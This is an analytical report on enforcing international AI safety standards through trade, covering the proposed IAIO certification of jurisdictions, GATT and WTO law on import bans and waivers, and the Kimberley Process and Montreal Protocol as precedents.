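The absence of the G7 matters most for safety. American companies make many of the most capable models, but the United States is not a member of WAICO, so WAICO cannot ask it for access to them as a member. China, which hosts WAICO, has authority over Chinese developers, but the treaty gives WAICO no power to inspect them either. The United States and China announced a separate dialogue on AI in September 2026, so they do not need WAICO to discuss their most sensitive concerns.

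WAICO could still do some useful safety work with the members it has. Their officials speak dozens of languages that few model developers test thoroughly, and many will regulate AI products that others built. Kenya could propose that WAICO and the institutes' network jointly try one published test method in Swahili, which is also spoken in Tanzania, another WAICO signatory. The two organizations would not have to recognize each other, and any national body that found the results convincing could submit them to the ISO and IEC subcommittee.

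## Proposals to enforce AI safety standards through trade

WAICO's treaty gives it no power to inspect AI developers, and the institutes' network has no treaty at all. Some researchers therefore propose enforcing AI safety standards through trade. A safety body would decide which countries supervise AI properly, and its members would refuse AI products from the rest. The body would need neither legal power over companies nor access to the Security Council. But its members would have to discriminate between trading partners, which WTO rules generally forbid. The Kimberley Process for diamonds and the Montreal Protocol for ozone-depleting chemicals also restricted trade with outsiders, and they dealt with this problem differently.

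### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole jurisdictions. A country would qualify if its laws adopted the international standards and its regulators could reliably enforce them. The IAIO would leave national regulators to inspect companies, partly because governments with leading AI companies would not want foreign inspectors to learn those companies' secrets.

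Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which a certified country would require three kinds of license:

- Developers would need one for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- Companies that train such models would need one that depended on their security and their past compliance.
- Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

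A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies for it, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

Members would enforce the standards through trade bans. They would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialized chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major jurisdictions could start the scheme and that their trade policies would then push others to join.

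In the strongest version, a country must write the trade bans into its own law to be certified. Governments usually enforce agreements weakly because each hopes another will take on the burden of punishing violators. Under this version, enforcement would continue unless a government acted to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few large markets could make the system collapse by leaving. It is also weak under trade law, because a member that lost a WTO case over its ban could not lift the ban without risking its own certificate.

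The proposal leaves open whether the IAIO would be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private organizations. The choice would affect its links with other bodies, since a non-profit, like ISO, could not sign treaties. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to work with existing efforts at ISO, the IEC, the OECD and the Council of Europe (a European human rights organization), but do not specify an agreement with any of them.

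### Aircraft, ships and money

The design copies three existing arrangements. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether countries meet ICAO standards, and can bar airlines from the United States if they come from countries that do not. China and the European Union have related rules.

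The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, audits its member states. Ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that doesn't meet its standards. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force checks whether countries have laws against money laundering and uses eleven outcomes to judge whether those laws work. It puts countries with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists.

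These bodies also help countries that fail to meet their standards. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

Trager and colleagues cite the fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers, as evidence that the aviation system works. They also report that 76 percent of countries complied with the Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent ten years earlier. Both comparisons are weak evidence for certification. Aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years for many other reasons, and Trager and colleagues note that a decline in money laundering is hard to measure.

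The aviation model also differs from the AI proposal in two ways that affect enforcement. Airport officials can tell which country licensed an airline, but a customs officer cannot tell where the model inside a robot was trained. And the WTO's services agreement largely excludes the right to fly into a country, so the United States can bar an airline without having to defend the decision under WTO law, while a ban on robots has no such exemption.

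### Later treaty proposals

Proposals since 2023 give existing organizations different roles. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that requires strict oversight of any model above a threshold of training computation. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

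Their plan builds on existing bodies, but the treaty and national laws would have to give the institutes that power. Governments would also have to agree on the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Most of the people who made them expected to revise their figure as algorithms improved.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) would put the United Nations at the center of AI governance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also worked on the IAIO proposal, led the program behind it with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It criticizes export controls and "technological blockades" as harmful to cooperation. Its contributors include many Chinese companies and institutes, so it suggests how a chip ban for uncertified countries would look from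 China.

Huang's framework convention would instead give the work to a new organization. Both his plan and Scholefield and colleagues' plan would rely on treaty obligations. The IAIO could begin without a treaty because each member would act through its own trade laws, but this makes it depend much more on what the WTO allows.

### A robot stopped at the border

Suppose Australia and Japan have IAIO certificates and Vietnam does not. Australia admits Japanese robots for home care but refuses similar robots from Vietnam because a Vietnamese company trained the model that controls them. All three countries belong to the WTO, and Vietnam complains.

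Australia would probably have broken three GATT rules. Article I:1 requires a member that gives an advantage to one country's products to extend it, immediately and unconditionally, to like products from every other member. Article XI:1 forbids import bans. Article XIII:1 forbids a member from banning one country's product unless it also bans like products from all other countries. Australia could recast its measure as a rule for all robots sold domestically, but Japanese robots would still qualify and Vietnamese ones would not, so the Article I problem would remain. A ban on sending chips to Vietnam would raise the same three problems, since these articles also cover exports.

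Australia would then turn to the general exceptions in Article XX. Paragraph (b) allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". A panel would weigh how important the ban's aim is, how much the ban contributes to that aim, and how severely the ban restricts trade. It would also ask whether Australia could reasonably use a less restrictive measure. Trager and colleagues think that the dangers of AI easily make the aim important enough and that restrictions in line with agreed standards would probably pass the whole test, though they concede that the result depends on the design.

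They are arguing for their own proposal, and this part seems optimistic. Vietnam would ask what the ban contributes to safety if the robot uses a small model that can do little harm. Australia might answer that the ban presses Vietnam to regulate its largest developers, but that is a rather indirect way to protect an Australian patient. Vietnam could also offer to have the robot tested in Australia, which would restrict trade less than a ban. Scholefield and colleagues quote a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. This weakens Vietnam's offer, but also makes it harder for Australia to explain what protection the Japanese certificate provides.

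If the ban passed that test, Australia would still have to satisfy the opening words of Article XX. Under them, a government may not apply a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that serves as a disguised restriction on trade.

The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the law served a legitimate purpose under the natural resources paragraph of Article XX, but rejected the way American officials applied it. They had demanded essentially the same program from every country, refused shrimp from boats that used the approved turtle-saving device if the boat's country had no certificate, and negotiated seriously with some governments but not others. The United States then agreed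 to accept programs of comparable effectiveness and tried to negotiate a treaty with the countries it had neglected. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

Trade law therefore does not rule out jurisdictional certification. Australia would have a reasonable case if the IAIO accepted different kinds of regulation that achieved similar results, gave Vietnam a fair hearing and explained its refusals. The shrimp case suggests that Australia would also need a way to admit a safe robot from an uncertified country. That would undermine the scheme, because companies could get their products admitted one at a time without their government adopting the standards.

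The IAIO's standards may not help Australia much under the TBT Agreement. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAIO could write the international standards on which the agreement relies. But the agreement covers standards for products and how they are made, not standards for how a government should run its regulator. Even if its membership were open enough to qualify, the IAIO would need to publish separate standards for the models or devices themselves.

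### The security exception

GATT Article XXI(b) lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The words "it considers" give the government a good deal of discretion. Trager and colleagues cite the clause to support their proposed bans but do not examine its conditions, which require that the action concern nuclear materials, arms or supplies for a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

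The United States has long maintained that World Trade Organization (WTO) panels cannot review a country's decision to restrict trade on security grounds. A panel rejected this view in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine over goods in transit. It decided for itself whether an emergency existed and found that the conflict between the two countries was one. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum because they found no emergency of the required kind.

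Article XXI of GATT would justify a ban on selling advanced chips to a hostile country's army much more easily than a ban on importing Vietnamese care robots. A general fear of advanced AI is serious, but not obviously an emergency between Australia and Vietnam. Article XXI(c) offers a stronger justification, since it covers action a government takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. If the Security Council ordered states to restrict trade in certain AI systems, they could comply without breaching GATT, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the order.

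Australia might ignore these difficulties, since it could appeal a defeat to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. But Vietnam might then retaliate informally, and smaller countries that depend on trade would have reason to stay out of the IAIO. Members that want more certainty can ask the WTO for a waiver.

### How the WTO grants a waiver

A waiver temporarily releases a member from a WTO obligation. Under Article IX:3 of the Agreement Establishing the WTO, members may grant one only in "exceptional circumstances". For trade in goods, a government first submits its request to the Council for Trade in Goods, which considers it for up to 90 days and then reports. The Ministerial Conference makes the final decision, or the General Council does when ministers are not meeting.

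Members try to reach consensus first. If they fail, three-quarters of all members (125 of 166) can approve the waiver. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, so 42 absences can defeat a request. In practice members almost never vote, and a single objection usually leads to more negotiation.

A decision to grant a waiver must explain the exceptional circumstances and set an end date. Members review any waiver longer than a year annually. The agenda in Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) lists seven waivers for review that December. Most covered trade preferences for poorer countries, and one exempted Cuba, which is not an IMF member, from GATT Article XV:6.

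*The Waiver Power of the WTO* (Feichtner, 2008) presents the power to waive WTO obligations as a way to open the organization to political debate about how to reconcile different public interests. Waivers suit AI better than litigation in one respect, because governments could decide how much trade they were willing to give up for safety instead of leaving three panelists to infer it from the 1947 text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

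### The Kimberley waiver for diamonds

In 1998 the campaign group Global Witness drew attention to rebels in Angola who paid for their war with diamonds, according to the British think tank ODI. Southern African producers began talks in Kimberley, South Africa, in 2000. The resulting certification scheme took effect on 1 January 2003, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Text Strongly Supports "Kimberley Process" Certification Scheme* (2003).

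Every shipment of rough diamonds between participants must carry a government certificate, and participants may not trade rough diamonds with anyone outside the scheme. The scheme applies to whole countries as well as individual shipments, because a government with inadequate controls can lose its place. A country that imports diamonds from one WTO member but refuses them from another treats its trading partners unequally, and the trade magazine JCK reported that this was why the matter went to the WTO.

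Eleven members asked for the waiver: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, South Korea, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They wanted legal certainty for their controls, according to Rediff (2003). The European Union did not ask for it, although it had adopted a regulation with the same kind of controls (European Union, 2002). Perhaps it thought the ordinary exceptions were enough.

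The Council for Trade in Goods recommended the waiver on 26 February 2003, and the General Council adopted it on 15 May. The waiver suspended GATT Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1, the same three that Australia would breach in the robot example. It covered only measures consistent with the scheme and necessary to stop trade in rough diamonds with nonparticipants. Other WTO members could get the same protection by notifying the WTO. The waiver applied retroactively from 1 January 2003 and ran to the end of 2006.

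The US Clean Diamond Trade Act could take effect only when the President certified that either a WTO waiver or a binding Security Council decision was in force. Bush (2003) gave that certification on 29 July in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Waiver Certification*. A national law on AI imports could include a similar condition, so that it would not take effect until the WTO had agreed.

Members have since renewed the waiver. The WTO's *Trade in goods* (2013) mentions an extension in 2012, and Global Affairs Canada lists another request for December 2024. Malaysia still cites the waiver to justify its diamond controls, according to the WTO.

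The WTO side of the arrangement has worked smoothly, but the Kimberley Process has had trouble adapting. It defines conflict diamonds as those that rebel movements sell to fight legitimate governments, so diamonds that pay for a government's own war fall outside it. Participants decide by consensus, and in November 2024 they failed for the third year running to address Russia's war against Ukraine, according to the EU diplomatic service's statement *Kimberley Process* (EEAS, 2024). In *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai*, the UK government blames Russia for using the consensus rule to block discussion. The EU and the G7 banned Russian diamonds outside the scheme. In 2025, a few participants blocked a wider definition after three years of work on reform, according to Parker's *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (2025).

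An AI body that worked this way could end up enforcing a definition of dangerous AI that was several years old. Its members would also find it harder to get the waiver than it was for rough diamonds. Rough diamonds are a single product that customs officers can recognize, and few governments wanted to defend the rebels' trade. AI is part of cars, phones and medical equipment, and uncertified countries with large exports would have good reason to object.

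### The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Its drafters feared that factories would simply move to countries that did not join. Article 4 therefore restricts trade with nonparties, in stages:

1. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from nonparties. A ban on exports to them followed in 1993.
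2. The parties then listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols. Parties that did not object to the list had to ban imports of these products from nonparties as well.
3. They also had to consider a ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible.

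The last step is close to what the IAIO would require. Its members would have to refuse goods that have AI anywhere in their supply chains, including a chair designed with the help of an uncertified model, even though the chair would contain no trace of the model. If parties to the Protocol could not manage such a ban for a handful of industrial chemicals, AI regulators should probably begin with products that contain a model.

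Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol lets parties trade as usual with a nonparty if they determine that it fully meets the control measures and has supplied the data to prove it. This exception makes the trade limits easier to defend under Article XX of GATT, because they depend on how a country treats the ozone layer and a government can avoid them without joining the treaty. A GATT official advised the negotiators that Article XX's health exception could cover such measures.

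The parties to the Montreal Protocol never sought a waiver for Article 4, and no government has challenged it in GATT or the WTO. Membership grew so quickly that there were soon few non-parties left to complain, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

Trade limits were only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay their additional costs. China and India joined only after the fund was agreed. Companies also developed substitutes for most uses of the restricted chemicals. An AI scheme that copied the trade bans without the funding would give countries less reason to join, and general-purpose AI models have no substitute comparable to a replacement coolant.

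### A closed club, or open criteria

Governments outside the IAIO would reasonably suspect that its safety standards served to protect its members' industries. A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, and Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, asks why they would defer to an international body when they can set standards and write export controls themselves. He also warns that rules for the most capable models could protect established companies from new competitors. Two of the people behind the IAIO proposal worked at Microsoft, though they took part in a personal capacity.

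Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, any state could see the requirements, meet them and gain access to the same markets. The IAIO would help countries build up their regulators, and its board would include states without advanced AI. A country that objected to the standards could try to change them from within the IAIO.

The shrimp and ozone cases suggest that open criteria answer much of the objection to the import ban, but they do less to answer the objection to the ban on chip exports. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving AI supply chain technologies, because governments also restrict these for other reasons. Vietnam could therefore adopt every standard, pass its audit and still not get the chips. This would make the promise of access much less likely to persuade outsiders to join.

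Trager and colleagues suggest that states with the most advanced AI industries might need reserved seats on the body that writes the criteria, as the leading nuclear countries have at the IAEA, because they might otherwise refuse to take part. Other members would then comply with standards they had less influence over. They also discuss a club of like-minded countries, which could start faster and share secrets more easily but would have less legitimacy outside its membership. A club could reduce this problem with an exception like the Protocol's for countries that comply without joining.

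### What certification would cost

Curl reviewed the budgets of twenty international organizations to estimate what an AI body would cost each year. His figures depend on what the body does:

| Main function | Estimated annual cost in US dollars |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | 5 million to 50 million |
| Coordinating policy | 50 million to 500 million |
| Enforcing standards | 50 million to 500 million |
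| Managing systemic risks and crises | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Joint research | 1 billion to 10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | 1 billion to 10 billion |

The IAIO would mainly enforce standards. Its cost might be near the lower end of that range if it audited only governments, and higher if many small countries asked it to monitor their companies. Curl suggests that it could charge for audits. Fees of some 200,000 dollars from each of about 45 companies would raise roughly 10 million dollars a year, at most a fifth of the cost.

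Members would have to supply most of the remaining funding. Curl recommends compulsory contributions based on what each country gains, as in the WTO, where members pay according to their share of trade. The body should be able to do its essential work even if every voluntary donor withdrew, because some of its decisions will anger powerful members. Curl considers political will a bigger obstacle than money for a body that enforces standards.

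These estimates cover only the organization's own budget. National governments would also have to pay regulators to supervise developers and customs officers to check imports, and manufacturers would have to document where each AI component came from. Trager and colleagues give the example of forestry, where auditors track certified wood from one company to the next. A robot's software supplier may update its model every month, so the robot maker would have to keep its records current long after the robot left the factory.
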